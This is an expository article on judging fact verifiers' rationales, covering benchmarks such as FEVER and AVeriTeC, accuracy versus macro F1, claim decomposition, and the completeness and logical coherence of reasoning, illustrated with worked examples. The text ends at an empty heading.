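# Judging a fact verifier's reasoning: completeness, logical coherence and faithfulness

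## Fact verifiers, their rationales and what a label score measures

A fact verifier is a model that decides whether a body of evidence supports a written claim. The evidence is one or more passages that a user supplies or that the system finds by searching. The verifier outputs a verdict, such as "supported" or "refuted". Many verifiers today are large language models, which can also write a rationale, the reasoning behind the verdict.

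Researchers test a verifier on a benchmark, a collection of claims for which people have already recorded the right answer. The recorded answer is the reference label, and a verdict counts as correct when it matches. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, built a large benchmark of 185,445 claims, which annotators wrote by rewording or altering sentences from Wikipedia. One claim is that the Rodney King riots happened in the most populous county in the United States. The evidence is drawn from sentences in two articles. One places the riots in Los Angeles County, and the other gives that county as the most populous in the country. The reference label is "supported", but neither article settles the claim alone, so a good rationale has to connect them.

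### What verifiers are for

The oldest use is checking what people say in public. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) collected 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had already investigated. Each claim comes with a label, a written justification for that label, and questions and answers drawn from the web. Some practitioners now leave such work to software. *Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026) describes running a home-built agent overnight on 82 photographs circulating on X. Caulfield thought very highly of the results, based on reading through the checks rather than on a score.

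Verifiers also check the output of other language models, which can state falsehoods fluently. Evaluation systems for long answers split each answer into small claims, check each one against a source or search results, and report the share that the evidence supports. If a biography contains T claims and the verifier finds support for S of them, the biography's factual precision is S/T.

The same number can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, where training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes two such rewards. One is the share of supported claims, with added terms for detail and relevance so that the model isn't rewarded for saying almost nothing. The other is binary and depends on whether a verifier finds a contradiction between the answer and retrieved documents. With either reward, the verifier's mistakes carry over to the trained model.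 According to *FARCA* (2026), existing methods typically use the verifier's output directly as supervision, without checking how reliable it is.

A reward can also be flawed when every verdict is correct. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) re-ran five methods for training models to be more factual. The main term in one method's reward is S/(1 + T), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. An answer with 4 of 5 claims supported scores 4/6, or 0.67, while one with 16 of 20 supported scores 16/21, or 0.76. An answer with more claims therefore scores higher even when the share of supported claims is the same, and a supported claim counts even if it is irrelevant to the question. Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of the trained model's biographies.

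### Two, three or four labels

Two labels are enough when the only question is whether a source supports a statement. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) used "attributable" and "not attributable" in *Verifying the Verifiers*, which compared 13 fact verifiers on claims from 14 benchmarks.

FEVER has three labels because evidence can support a claim, contradict it ("refuted") or leave it open ("not enough information"). The last two can be hard to tell apart. Thorne and colleagues discuss the claim that Shakira is Canadian, paired with a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer. They advised annotators to choose "not enough information", since a person can hold two citizenships.

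AVeriTeC adds a fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", for claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context. In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier that does its own web searches, and used a common set of four labels across benchmarks. Their fourth label is narrower, covering claims for which credible and directly relevant evidence points both ways and there is no sufficient basis for resolving the conflict.

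Comparing results across labelling schemes requires merging labels. Seo and colleagues merge "contradictory" into "not attributable" when a dataset has three labels. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, count "conflicting evidence" as "not enough information" on the benchmarks that lack a fourth label. Merging hides some errors. For example, if a verifier answers "not enough information" when the evidence plainly refutes the claim, its error under three labels is scored as correct once they are merged into two.

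### Accuracy and macro F1

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the reference label. It is easy to read, but it misleads when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose a benchmark has ten claims, eight with the reference label "supported" and two with "not supported". Verifier A answers "supported" every time and gets eight verdicts right. Verifier B also gets eight right, because it catches both unsupported claims but wrongly rejects two of the supported ones.

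Macro F1 separates the two. For each label, precision (P) is the share of the verifier's verdicts with that label that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of claims with that reference label that the verifier labels correctly. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either P or R is low. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 values across labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

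All six of verifier B's "supported" verdicts are correct, so its precision on that label is 100%. They cover six of the eight supported claims, so recall is 75% and F1 is 86%. Two of its four "not supported" verdicts are correct, so precision is 50%. Those two cover both unsupported claims, so recall is 100% and F1 is 67%. The average of the two F1 scores is 76%. Verifier A has an F1 of 89% on "supported", the more common label, and by convention zero on "not supported", which it never uses.

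| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 8 supported claims | 8 | 6 |
| Correct on the 2 unsupported claims | 0 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| F1 for "supported" | 89% | 86% |
| F1 for "not supported" | 0% | 67% |
| Macro F1 | 44% | 76% |

Macro F1 is calculated in two ways. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that some researchers average the F1 values of the labels, as here, while others average precision and recall over the labels and then compute F1 from the two averages. The second formula would give verifier B 81%. The two results can differ by as much as 50 points, and the formulas can rank two systems in opposite orders. Opitz and Burst recommend averaging the F1 values because the other formula favours systems whose errors are heavily skewed towards one label.

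Real benchmarks are often as lopsided as the invented one. Journalists tend to investigate false or misleading claims, and 62% of the AVeriTeC test claims are labelled "refuted". A program that always printed "refuted" would reach 62% accuracy there and a macro F1 of about 19%. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) say that the two measures can differ by up to 20 points for a single model. The verifier that Wang and colleagues trained averages 70.39% accuracy and 63.30% macro F1 over six benchmarks. Macro F1 is the better guide when labels are uneven, but like accuracy, it is computed only from a list of verdicts and a list of reference labels.

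### Sub-claims, and one verdict reached in opposite ways

A claim often has two or more sub-claims, which are parts that a verifier can check separately. For example, the invented claim "The Tarn Bridge opened in 1931, and its designer was Ada Lind" has one sub-claim about the year and one about the designer. An aggregation rule combines the findings on the sub-claims into a verdict on the whole claim. Under the usual rule, the claim counts as supported only if the evidence supports every sub-claim.

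*CLATTER* (Eliav, Cattan and colleagues, 2025), a method that instructs language models to reason in this order, gives the version for three labels. The evidence refutes the claim if it contradicts at least one sub-claim. If it contradicts none but leaves at least one open, the whole claim stays open. With two labels, both outcomes become "not supported".

Suppose the evidence is a short article according to which the Tarn Bridge opened in 1931 and was designed by Karl Moe. The reference label is "not supported", and two verifiers both return that verdict. According to the first verifier's rationale, the year matches but the designer was Moe, not Lind. According to the second's, the article confirms Lind as the designer but gives 1913 as the opening year. The second rationale is wrong on both sub-claims, so an editor who relied on it would change the correct date and leave the wrong name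 in place.

Accuracy counts one correct verdict for each verifier. If the two gave the same verdicts across a whole benchmark, they would have the same counts in a table like the one above, and the same precision, recall, F1 and macro F1, because none of these formulas includes the rationale. Training also ignores the rationale when the reward is for a correct verdict. Wang and colleagues observe that runs ending in the same answer receive identical credit for the outcome, even when they gathered their evidence very differently.

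The aggregation rule makes such coincidences easy for negative verdicts. With two sub-claims, three of the four patterns of findings lead to "not supported". With n sub-claims, all but one of the 2ⁿ patterns do. A verifier can therefore find the wrong part of a claim unsupported and still give the right label. A "supported" verdict is stricter, because a verifier that follows the rule must find support for every part. But it may take that support from a sentence about a different bridge, or break the rule by skipping a part.

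### The FEVER score

Researchers noticed early that a verifier can give the right label without a good basis, and they first responded by scoring the evidence too. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition in which each system had to return a label and the Wikipedia sentences that justify it. The main measure, the FEVER score, is the share of claims for which the label is correct and the returned sentences include at least one complete evidence set, meaning a minimal group of sentences that fully supports or refutes the claim. A correct "not enough information" label needs no evidence. For the claim about the Rodney King riots, a system that returned only the sentence about the riots would get no credit for answering "supported".

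The extra condition changed the results considerably. The winning system had a label accuracy of 68.21% and a FEVER score of 64.21%, so it seldom found the right label without the evidence. Another entry would have looked like a respectable mid-ranking system on its label accuracy of 57.32%, but its FEVER score was only 22.89% because most of its correct labels came without a complete evidence set.

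Later competitions kept the idea but loosened the matching, because many different pages on the open web can establish the same fact. For the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) describes a procedure in which a language model breaks the reference evidence into single facts and compares them with what the system found. In *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) count a verdict only if the system's evidence score, based on how much of the reference evidence it recovers, reaches 0.3. They also ask for a written justification and report how well it matches one written by a human annotator, but this does not affect the main score.

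A verifier can have the right evidence and still use it badly. Pavlíček and colleagues tracked the reference evidence through a verifier on 293 claims. In a condition that made the evidence easy to find, one search returned a complete set for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The verifier still answered "not enough information" to 34 claims that the evidence should have settled, and the model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases the model itself gave that answer, and in the other 18 the system's automatic checks replaced a definite verdict. These failures produce wrong labels, which lower a label score. But a verifier that returns the right sentences and the right label, and connects them with a bad argument, receives full marks on the FEVER score and on each of its successors.

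### Three criteria for the rationale

Seo and colleagues wrote three criteria for judging a verifier's rationale, as instructions for language models that served as judges in an audit of benchmark labels. A rationale is complete if it explicitly checks every critical part of the claim, whether or not it checks them correctly. It is logically coherent if the reasoning, taken as written, supports the verdict, whether or not the individual steps are correct. It is faithful if each step is sound and justified.

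These names are not standard. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of how researchers grade written reasoning, found the terminology highly inconsistent. "Faithfulness" in particular can also mean that the text accurately reports how the model reached its answer. As Seo and colleagues define the terms, the second Tarn Bridge rationale is complete, because it covers both the year and the designer. It is also logically coherent, because a wrong date would make the claim false. It fails only on faithfulness, because the article gives neither the date nor the designer that the rationale attributes to it.

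## Completeness: whether every part of the claim is checked

Seo and colleagues call a rationale complete if the verifier "explicitly verifies all critical components of the given statement, regardless of verification accuracy". The score is 1 or 0, so a rationale that checks four of five parts gets the same 0 as one that checks none.

Eliav and colleagues turned a similar idea into a formula. Their method has a model write out the sub-claims before checking them, and the formula applies to that list. Let H be the content of the claim and h₁, h₂, …, hₙ the sub-claims:

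Completeness = 1 if H ⊆ h₁ ∪ h₂ ∪ … ∪ hₙ, and 0 otherwise

The sub-claims together must contain everything in the claim. An omission is most dangerous when the evidence contradicts the omitted part, because the verifier may then approve a false claim.

The formula and the definition can give different results, so a rationale should be judged more by its checks than by its list of sub-claims. A verifier might list both Tarn Bridge sub-claims, check only the year and announce a verdict. Its list satisfies the formula, but its rationale is incomplete by Seo and colleagues' definition, which requires an explicit check. A verifier can also satisfy the formula without splitting the claim at all, because a list whose only item is the original claim trivially contains everything in it.

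### Soundness, evidence and length

Eliav and colleagues score a decomposition's soundness separately from its completeness. Soundness is the share of sub-claims that the claim entails, meaning those that must be true whenever the claim is. A low score indicates invented content, rather than the lost content that lowers completeness. The table shows four ways to split the claim that the Tarn Bridge opened in 1931 and that Ada Lind designed it.

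| Sub-claims | Soundness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931 | 1/1 | 0 |
| The bridge opened in 1931; Lind designed it | 2/2 | 1 |
| The bridge opened in 1931; Lind designed it; Lind was Norwegian | 2/3 | 1 |
| The bridge opened in 1931; Lind was Norwegian | 1/2 | 0 |

An invented sub-claim can do as much harm as a lost one. If the evidence supports the year and the designer but doesn't mention Lind's nationality, a verifier that requires support for every sub-claim will reject a claim it should accept. *DecMetrics* (2025) scores decompositions for "completeness" and "correctness". It reports about 93% to 94% on completeness and 99% on correctness for several versions of one decomposition model, so lost content seems to have been the bigger problem.

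Completeness is also different from having enough evidence. Suppose the article on the Tarn Bridge gives the year but no designer. A rationale that confirms the year and reports that it found no designer is complete, even though the evidence doesn't cover the whole claim. If the article does name the designer but the rationale doesn't check that part, the rationale is incomplete despite having sufficient evidence. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) sets a condition on the evidence rather than the rationale. A passage counts as a warrant only if it entails the full claim, so merely accompanying the claim isn't enough.

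The length of a rationale does not determine whether it is complete. "The article gives 1931 and Karl Moe, so the year is right and the designer is wrong" covers both parts of the claim in one sentence. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote roughly 300 words about a claim from motor racing and missed part of it.

### The youngest son of Romulus Kolles

The motor-racing claim comes from Seo and colleagues' collection of verifier errors. The claim describes an unnamed man as a co-founder of ByKolles Racing and as Romulus Kolles's youngest son. It adds that he used to be managing director and team principal at Spyker, a Formula One team that became Force India after a sale at the end of 2007. The evidence is a text about Colin Kolles and the teams he worked for.

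GPT-4o checked the claim in three numbered steps. It first identified the man as Colin Kolles, who founded ByKolles Racing with his father Romulus. It then confirmed his jobs at Spyker, and finally the sale and the new name. Next it repeated the whole claim, including the description of Kolles as the youngest son, but when it listed what it had established, it described him only as "one of the sons". GPT-4o concluded that the document supported all parts of the claim and gave the verdict "attributable".

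One of the sons could be the eldest. To check the claim fully, GPT-4o needed to find the brothers' birth order or report that the document doesn't give it. Two annotators judged the reasoning incorrect, and Seo and colleagues classified the case as a missed detail, their largest category of errors. Yet GPT-4o-mini, the smaller model they used as a judge, had already judged the rationale complete. Repeating the claim may have helped the rationale pass, since a judge that looks for the words "youngest son" will find them there.

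Another error in the collection looks similar but is a failure of faithfulness. The claim is that a city council unanimously approved closing an alley so that a local technology company could expand. The evidence is a transcript in which speakers praise the plan and the motion carries. OpenAI's o3-mini reasoned that the words "motion carries" and the lack of dissenting comments implied unanimous support. This inference is bad because a motion can carry by one vote. The rationale is still complete on this point, since o3-mini did address the word "unanimously".

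GPT-4o's rationale is incomplete if "youngest" is a separate part of the claim. It should be, since a man can be a son of Romulus Kolles without being the youngest, and a verifier can check the two facts separately. If "youngest son" were a single part, the same defence would apply here, and the rationale would be complete but unfaithful, because GPT-4o would have checked the phrase and wrongly accepted "one of the sons" as good enough.

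### Which parts are critical

Seo and colleagues' definition covers only "critical" components, but they don't define "critical". Their instructions to the judge are stricter. A response scores 1 only if it checks "every aspect" of the claim, which can include many unimportant ones.

A strict checker can reject work that people would accept, as results from a related task show. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whether an AI assistant's work meets a list of written requirements. Its verdicts differed from those of human annotators on 65 of 2,586 requirements. In 34 of those cases, the system marked a requirement as unmet because of its literal wording or a single subclause, while the annotators thought the work satisfied it overall. For example, one report had to give a subscription's next billing date as May 22, 2026.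 The report gave "May 22", and the system rejected it for the missing year.

In six disagreements, by contrast, the system accepted what the annotators rejected. For example, one requirement was that a report state debt payments of $2,040, and the system accepted two separate entries, $1,470 and $570, because they add up to that amount. In 62 of the 65 cases, the dispute was about how to read the requirement, not about what the evidence showed. Whether a detail is critical depends on what the reader needs the claim for. A missing year hardly matters in the date of the next subscription payment, but it may be essential in the date of a bridge's opening.

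Researchers met the same difficulty before large language models wrote rationales. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, trained systems to explain verdicts from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, by picking four sentences from its much longer reports. Three people ranked the explanations on several criteria, including "coverage", which means that the explanation contains the important information and "doesn't miss any important points that contribute to the fact-check". On coverage, the justifications by PolitiFact's own writers ranked best, with an average of 1.48, where 1 is the top. A system trained to predict the verdict as well as explain it averaged 1.68, and one trained only to explain averaged 1.89. However, the system trained only to explain scored slightly higher on an automatic measure of word overlap with the human justifications.

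The raters often disagreed about coverage. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) repeated the coverage ranking for 40 claims with three doctoral students and got the same overall order, with an agreement of 0.35. One student preferred the system trained on both tasks to the human writers.

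Coverage differs from completeness in two ways. It is judged against the important points of the fact check, which may include background that the claim never mentions. It also ranks explanations against each other, so the best of three comes first even if all three skip a part of the claim. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) kept the ranking but asked whether an explanation captures all the salient information in the input that matters for the fact check.

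### How finely to split a claim

Many methods split a claim until each piece is "atomic", but researchers disagree about what that means. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) proposes that an atomic claim can't be divided further without losing meaning, carries enough information to stay consistent with the original, and states a fact worth verifying. The first two properties are in tension because every further split removes some context.

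Eliav and colleagues' prompts split the short claim "A blue motorcycle parked by paint-chipped doors" in two ways. The coarser split has two pieces, "A blue motorcycle parked by doors" and "A motorcycle parked by paint-chipped doors". The finer one has five: the motorcycle is blue, it is parked, the doors are paint, the door is paint-chipped, and the motorcycle is next to the doors. The finer split gives the motorcycle's colour its own check, whereas a verifier using the coarser one may overlook the colour after finding a motorcycle near some doors. But splitting a claim into more pieces also creates more chances to include something the claim doesn't entail, such as "the doors are paint", presumably a slip for "painted".

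When decomposition leaves a statement with several parts as one unit, a verifier can accept the whole statement on evidence that supports only some of them. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this as a recurring pattern among its errors. *QuanTemp* (2024), a benchmark of claims about numbers, gives examples of wrong verdicts caused by splitting claims too little and by splitting them too much. Comparisons were especially hard because the verifier has to separate the quantities and then reason about them together. Splitting claims still improved macro F1 by 31.6% on this benchmark.

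Splitting a claim into very small pieces causes problems when the verdicts on those pieces are combined. In the *DecMetrics* experiments, fact-checking systems did slightly worse on atomic claims than on whole ones. *DecMetrics* suggests this is because every piece must be supported, including inessential pieces that are hard to verify. If a verifier wrongly rejects one of a long claim's twenty pieces, the whole claim fails.

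Researchers inspected 120 decompositions by hand for *VetScore* (2026), a system that checks answers to veterinary questions, and found problems in 11. Five slightly changed the meaning, three did not split a passage enough, two contained a word such as "it" with nothing to refer to, and one produced an uninformative claim. No decomposition omitted or invented content, and correcting the faulty ones changed the system's scores very little. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one system in a narrow field.

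No single level of detail for splitting claims suits every verifier. According to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), the effect of splitting varies with the length of the input and the strength of the verifier. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that guarantees splitting a claim into atoms preserves its truth. A judge of completeness should therefore compare the rationale with the original claim, not only with the verifier's list of sub-claims.

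### Qualifiers and words such as "all"

Qualifiers are easy to overlook because a claim still makes sense without them. Atanasova and colleagues give the example of a claim that the last major oil spill from an American drilling accident happened in 1969. The country's largest well blowout was that year, but two of the world's largest blowouts happened in the United States in 1970, and scientists told PolitiFact that much smaller spills had been devastating. PolitiFact rated the claim "half-true". A rationale that confirmed the date and place of the 1969 spill would have covered most of the claim but not the two disputed words, "last" and "major".

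Words such as "all", "never" and "completely" change how much evidence a verifier needs. One councillor's vote is enough to support "some councillors voted yes", but "all councillors voted yes" needs a record that covers the whole council. If a decomposition drops "all" and leaves "councillors voted yes", a verifier can support the reduced claim with a few names. *LOREFACT* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that made this sort of error when it accepted the claim that seasonal temperature variations would completely disappear if the Earth's axis had no tilt. Xie and colleagues say the system reasoned in the right direction but overlooked how absolute the claim was.

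A claim can imply more than it literally says. "Some of the councillors paid their taxes" suggests that others did not, although it would be literally true if all of them had paid. *SoK* warns that a decomposition can preserve the truth of a claim and still lose what a reader would infer from it. Seo and colleagues' definition doesn't settle whether an implied statement is a component. Checking the literal content may be enough for a verifier that compares a summary with a document, but it often isn't enough for political claims, which is why some benchmarks have a label for claims that are technically true but misleading.

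### True facts joined by a false link

A connecting word such as "because" can also be part of the claim. Xie and colleagues give the example "Because Mars has a smaller mass than Earth, it rotates slower than Earth." Mars does have a smaller mass and rotate more slowly, but a planet's mass doesn't directly determine how fast it rotates. A verifier that splits the sentence into two facts will find both true and approve it. Eliav and colleagues' formula gives this split a completeness score of 0, since neither sub-claim contains the "because".

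Xie and colleagues first tried three existing fact-checking systems on 50 statements from PolitiFact that involved a logical relation. All three split a text into claims and check each one. SAFE missed the relation in 60% of the statements, VeriScore in 78% and Factcheck-GPT in 48%.

For a larger test, they had GPT-4o write 1,080 texts on 36 topics. For each text, the model first produced ten correct and ten incorrect claims. It then combined claims into sentences that linked them by cause, condition, time order or contrast, and worked these sentences into a longer answer. Each planned sentence had to contain an error, either in the link or in one of the facts. Annotators examined 5,706 such sentences in the finished texts and judged the link false in 4,429. Two annotators working independently agreed in 92% of cases, and a third settled the rest.

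The three systems found between 1% and 3% of the logical relations in these texts. Xie and colleagues' system has a separate step for these relations, in which GPT-4o identifies the type of relation and five language models vote on whether it holds in light of search results. The system found 80% of the relations with this step and 1% without it. So the omissions come largely from the procedure, since a system that checks only single facts cannot detect when one fact is wrongly given as the reason for another.

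The percentages don't apply to ordinary writing, because GPT-4o was told to put the errors into the generated texts, and the PolitiFact sample was small and included only statements with a logical relation. The same three systems caught 22% to 52% of the relations in that sample, far more than in the generated texts, so the kind of text matters. Even the system with the extra step missed links that the wording left implicit. When a sentence joined coral bleaching and falling fish populations with "meanwhile", the system treated them as two unrelated observations.

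Even when no "because" links two facts, a source can support each one separately but not the combination. Eliav and colleagues describe a source that mentions two women named Ann Jansson, a Swedish former footballer and a racewalker who won a medal at the European Athletics Championships. The claim is that the footballer won the medal. Split in two, it becomes "Ann Jansson is a Swedish former footballer" and "Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships", and the source supports each sentence. The split loses the information that both sentences are about the same person. Eliav and colleagues therefore told their models to check combinations of facts, but in the rationales they read by hand, the models never found a contradiction this way.

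### When one failed part settles the verdict

Under the usual aggregation rule, a claim is "not supported" if any part of it fails. Suppose a verifier finds that Karl Moe, not Ada Lind, designed the Tarn Bridge, and returns "not supported" without checking the year. Is its rationale complete?

The definition refers to the components of the claim and has no exception for negative verdicts, so read literally, it makes such a rationale incomplete. The judge's instructions also give 0 to a response that covers only some of the facts. Checking every component is useful in practice too. An editor who is correcting the sentence needs to know whether the year is also right, and if the verifier has misread the designer's name, the rationale contains nothing else to support the verdict.

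The opposite answer rests on the word "critical". Once the verifier finds that the designer is wrong, nothing it learns about the year can change the verdict, so the year is no longer critical. Stopping early also saves work. If a claim has five parts, one of them false, and a verifier checks them in random order until it finds the false one, it checks all five only when the false one comes last, which happens 20% of the time. Under the literal reading, the other 80% of its rationales would count as incomplete, even though each proves its verdict.

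Whether a verifier must check every part also depends on the set of labels. When the labels are "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", a part that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts doesn't settle the verdict, because the evidence may still contradict another part. If the article names no designer but contradicts the claim by giving 1913 as the opening year, a verifier that stops after the designer will answer "not enough information", when the right verdict is "refuted". Stopping early is riskier still when there is a label for mixed claims, such as the "conflicting" label that *QuanTemp* uses for claims that are partly incorrect. A verifier that stops at the first false part can't tell such a claim from one that is entirely false.

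Stopping early is therefore a sound way to reach some verdicts, but the literal reading is the better basis for a completeness score because a judge can apply it without seeing the verdict. Under the permissive reading, the judge has to know the verdict and the set of labels before deciding which parts were critical.

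## Logical coherence: whether the reasoning supports the verdict

A verifier can check every part of a claim and still give a verdict that contradicts its own findings. Seo and colleagues call a rationale logically coherent if its reasoning "logically aligns with its final verdict", even when individual steps are mistaken. A judge therefore takes the findings in the rationale as given and checks only whether they lead to the verdict. The judge doesn't need to read the evidence for this, but must know what each label means and how findings on the parts of a claim combine into a verdict.

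Eliav and colleagues turn the test into a formula for verifiers that report a finding on each sub-claim. Let v₁, v₂, …, vₙ be those findings, f the aggregation rule and V the verdict on the whole claim:

Aggregation = 1 if V = f(v₁, v₂, …, vₙ), and 0 otherwise

Logical coherence is judged on the verifier's own findings, whether or not they are correct. Two reasoning models had perfect scores on this measure in the sample that Eliav and colleagues read by hand.

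In the invented Tarn Bridge example, the claim is that the bridge opened in 1931 and that Ada Lind designed it. The article gives the same year but a different designer, Karl Moe, so the correct verdict is "not supported". The table shows four possible rationales.

| Findings in the rationale | Verdict | Coherent? | Verdict correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year is right; Moe was the designer | Not supported | Yes | Yes |
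| The year is right; Lind was the designer | Supported | Yes | No |
| The year is right; Moe was the designer | Supported | No | No |
| The year is right; Lind was the designer | Not supported | No | Yes |

A rationale that wrongly names Lind and concludes "supported" is coherent, because the verdict follows from the mistake. If the rationale correctly names Moe but still concludes "supported", it is incoherent, even though both of its findings are true. The rationale in the last row has a false finding and a verdict that doesn't follow from it. These two errors cancel out, so the verdict is correct and counts as a success in an accuracy score.

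Coherence is a weak test of negative verdicts when there are only two labels. Suppose a claim has two sub-claims, and a verifier can find each one supported, contradicted or left open by the evidence. Of the nine patterns of findings, eight fit "not supported". With three labels, one pattern fits "supported", three fit "not enough information" and five fit "refuted", so a verdict that doesn't match the findings is easier to detect.

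The formula can also score a rationale too high, because it uses only the findings that the verifier wrote down. "The year matches, so the claim is supported" scores 1, since its only finding is positive. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the claim has a second part. By contrast, GPT-4o's rationale about the youngest son of Romulus Kolles is incomplete but coherent. It includes the assertion that the document supports every part of the claim, which would justify the verdict if it were true.

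Seo and colleagues' instructions to the judge are stricter than their definition of coherence. The judge must give 0 if the rationale contradicts itself, jumps to an arbitrary conclusion or misapplies the labels, and must also check "alignment with the given evidence". A judge who follows the last instruction could fail the rationale that wrongly names Lind, even though the definition excludes such mistakes. Coherence and step-validity scores may therefore overlap more than the definitions suggest.

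Earlier work compared explanations with the claim rather than with the verdict. Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, proposed three coherence properties. Strong global coherence requires every sentence of an explanation to entail the claim. Weak global coherence requires only that no sentence contradict the claim. Local coherence requires that no two sentences contradict each other. The global properties suit claims that the evidence supports. When the evidence refutes a claim, a good explanation has to contradict it, so the explanation should be compared with the verdict that the claim is false. Local coherence matters whatever the verdict, and it rules out a fault that the aggregation formula can miss, such as a rationale that gives a bridge's opening year as 1931 in one sentence and 1913 in another.

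None of these tests shows what caused the verdict, because a model can write a coherent rationale for a verdict it has already reached.

### The Labor Day case

Pavlíček and colleagues describe a clear failure of coherence. The claim, from FEVER, is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The system retrieved the reference evidence, a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. The verifier, a 9-billion-parameter version of the open-weight language model Qwen 3.5, reasoned that the evidence refutes the claim and marked the sentence as refuting, but then entered "supported" in the verdict field.

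The model's reasoning correctly led to "refuted", but the model recorded "supported". Before the system returned an answer, a program found that this verdict had no supporting passage and changed it to "not enough information". This prevented a false approval, but the final verdict was still wrong and didn't fit the reasoning. A user who received it might look for more evidence, although the system already had the sentence that settles the claim.

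The same thing happened with four other claims among the 293 that Pavlíček and colleagues tested. In all five cases the reasoning concluded "refuted", which matched the reference label, but the verdict field contained "supported". Two of the five claims contain a negation, such as "is incapable of". Negation may make this error more likely, because a sentence confirming that Labor Day honours workers can look like support for the claim it refutes, but it can't explain the other three cases.

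Larger models make the mistake too. Pavlíček and colleagues gave the same evidence to ten models with 9 to 122 billion parameters. In 27 of 2,930 attempts, just under 1%, a model recorded "supported" or "refuted" even though all its confident passage assessments favoured the opposite verdict. Eight of the ten models did this at least once. The count covers only disagreements between the verdict and the passage assessments, so it may miss contradictions in the written reasoning.

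When a verdict and its reasoning disagree, the reasoning is often more accurate. The passage assessments agreed with the reference label in all 14 such cases from the three Qwen models, but in only 5 of the 13 from the other models.

### Contradictions in draft-verify-revise pipelines

Some systems use one language model to draft an answer, a second to criticise the draft and a third to revise it. Ekekezie (2026), in *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?*, used fixed drafts and critiques to test whether models at the last stage can distinguish good critiques from bad ones. In one example, a patient takes 20 mg of a drug, up from 15 mg six weeks earlier, and the draft proposes 25 mg. The draft must also name the "previous dose" to return to if there are side effects. The right answer is 20 mg, the dose before the proposed change, but the patient's record lists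 15 mg under "Previous Dose".

The tested model wrote a rationale and recorded whether the critique was "correct" or "incorrect". Ekekezie reports two contradictions from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model:

- The draft was right and the critique wrong. The model's rationale concluded that the critique was mistaken, but the model recorded "correct". The trial counted as an error.
- The draft was wrong and the critique right. The model's rationale rejected the critique because of the labelled field, but the model recorded "correct". The trial counted as a success.

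Both rationales are incoherent, but only one of them lowers an accuracy score. Ekekezie did not measure how often such contradictions occurred, and analysed rationales only from trials with wrong verdicts, which would have excluded any contradiction that happened to produce the right verdict. The wording of the task may also make reversals more likely. Every critique asserts that the draft contains an error, so a model that agrees with the draft has to record "incorrect".

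A rationale can include a point against its own verdict and still be coherent. In one trial, Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote that going back to the current version of some software was "logically the correct action", and then accepted a critique that called this an error. Its reason was that the draft had called the current version the previous one, contrary to the labels in the prompt. The reason is poor, but it leads to the verdict. Of the 1,310 trials in which models wrongly accepted a critique, 431 followed this pattern, with a rationale that gave the right interpretation and then set it aside in favour of the labels.

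In another trial, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with the critique that the draft was wrong, but recorded the critique as "incorrect" because its reasoning was muddled. This is coherent if the label applies to the critique's argument, but not if it applies to the conclusion. The instructions defined "correct" only as "the grader was right", which could mean either.

### Partly true claims and conflicting evidence

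The meaning of the labels matters just as much when a claim is partly true. Suppose a rationale finds that a claim about the Tarn Bridge gives the right year but the wrong designer. Under Eliav and colleagues' rule for three labels, the evidence refutes the claim. The *QuanTemp* benchmark labels partly incorrect claims "conflicting", and PolitiFact might call this one "half-true". Each verdict is coherent under its own scheme, so a judge can't apply the test without knowing which scheme the verifier was using.

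Eliav and colleagues decided against a "partially correct" label because it doesn't show whether the evidence contradicts the rest of the claim or leaves it open. They also decided against averaging the findings, a method used in some earlier work. An average has the same drawback, since the Tarn Bridge claim scores 0.5 whether the article names a different designer or none.

Evidence conflicts in a stricter sense when sources disagree about the same part of a claim. Suppose a claim says that a bridge opened in 1931, and one article gives that year but another gives 1913. If the rationale gives no reason to prefer either article, the coherent verdict is "conflicting evidence", or "not enough information" if the scheme has no label for conflict. But if the rationale establishes that the 1913 article describes an older bridge on the same site, the disagreement is resolved and "supported" is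 coherent. A judge should therefore check how the rationale deals with the conflict, since counting the passages on each side isn't enough.

Models may confuse a partly true claim with conflicting evidence. In one of Pavlíček and colleagues' cases, Qwen labelled a two-part claim "conflicting evidence", although it had no well-grounded passage for one of the two sides. The reference label was "refuted".

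### Refuted, or not enough information

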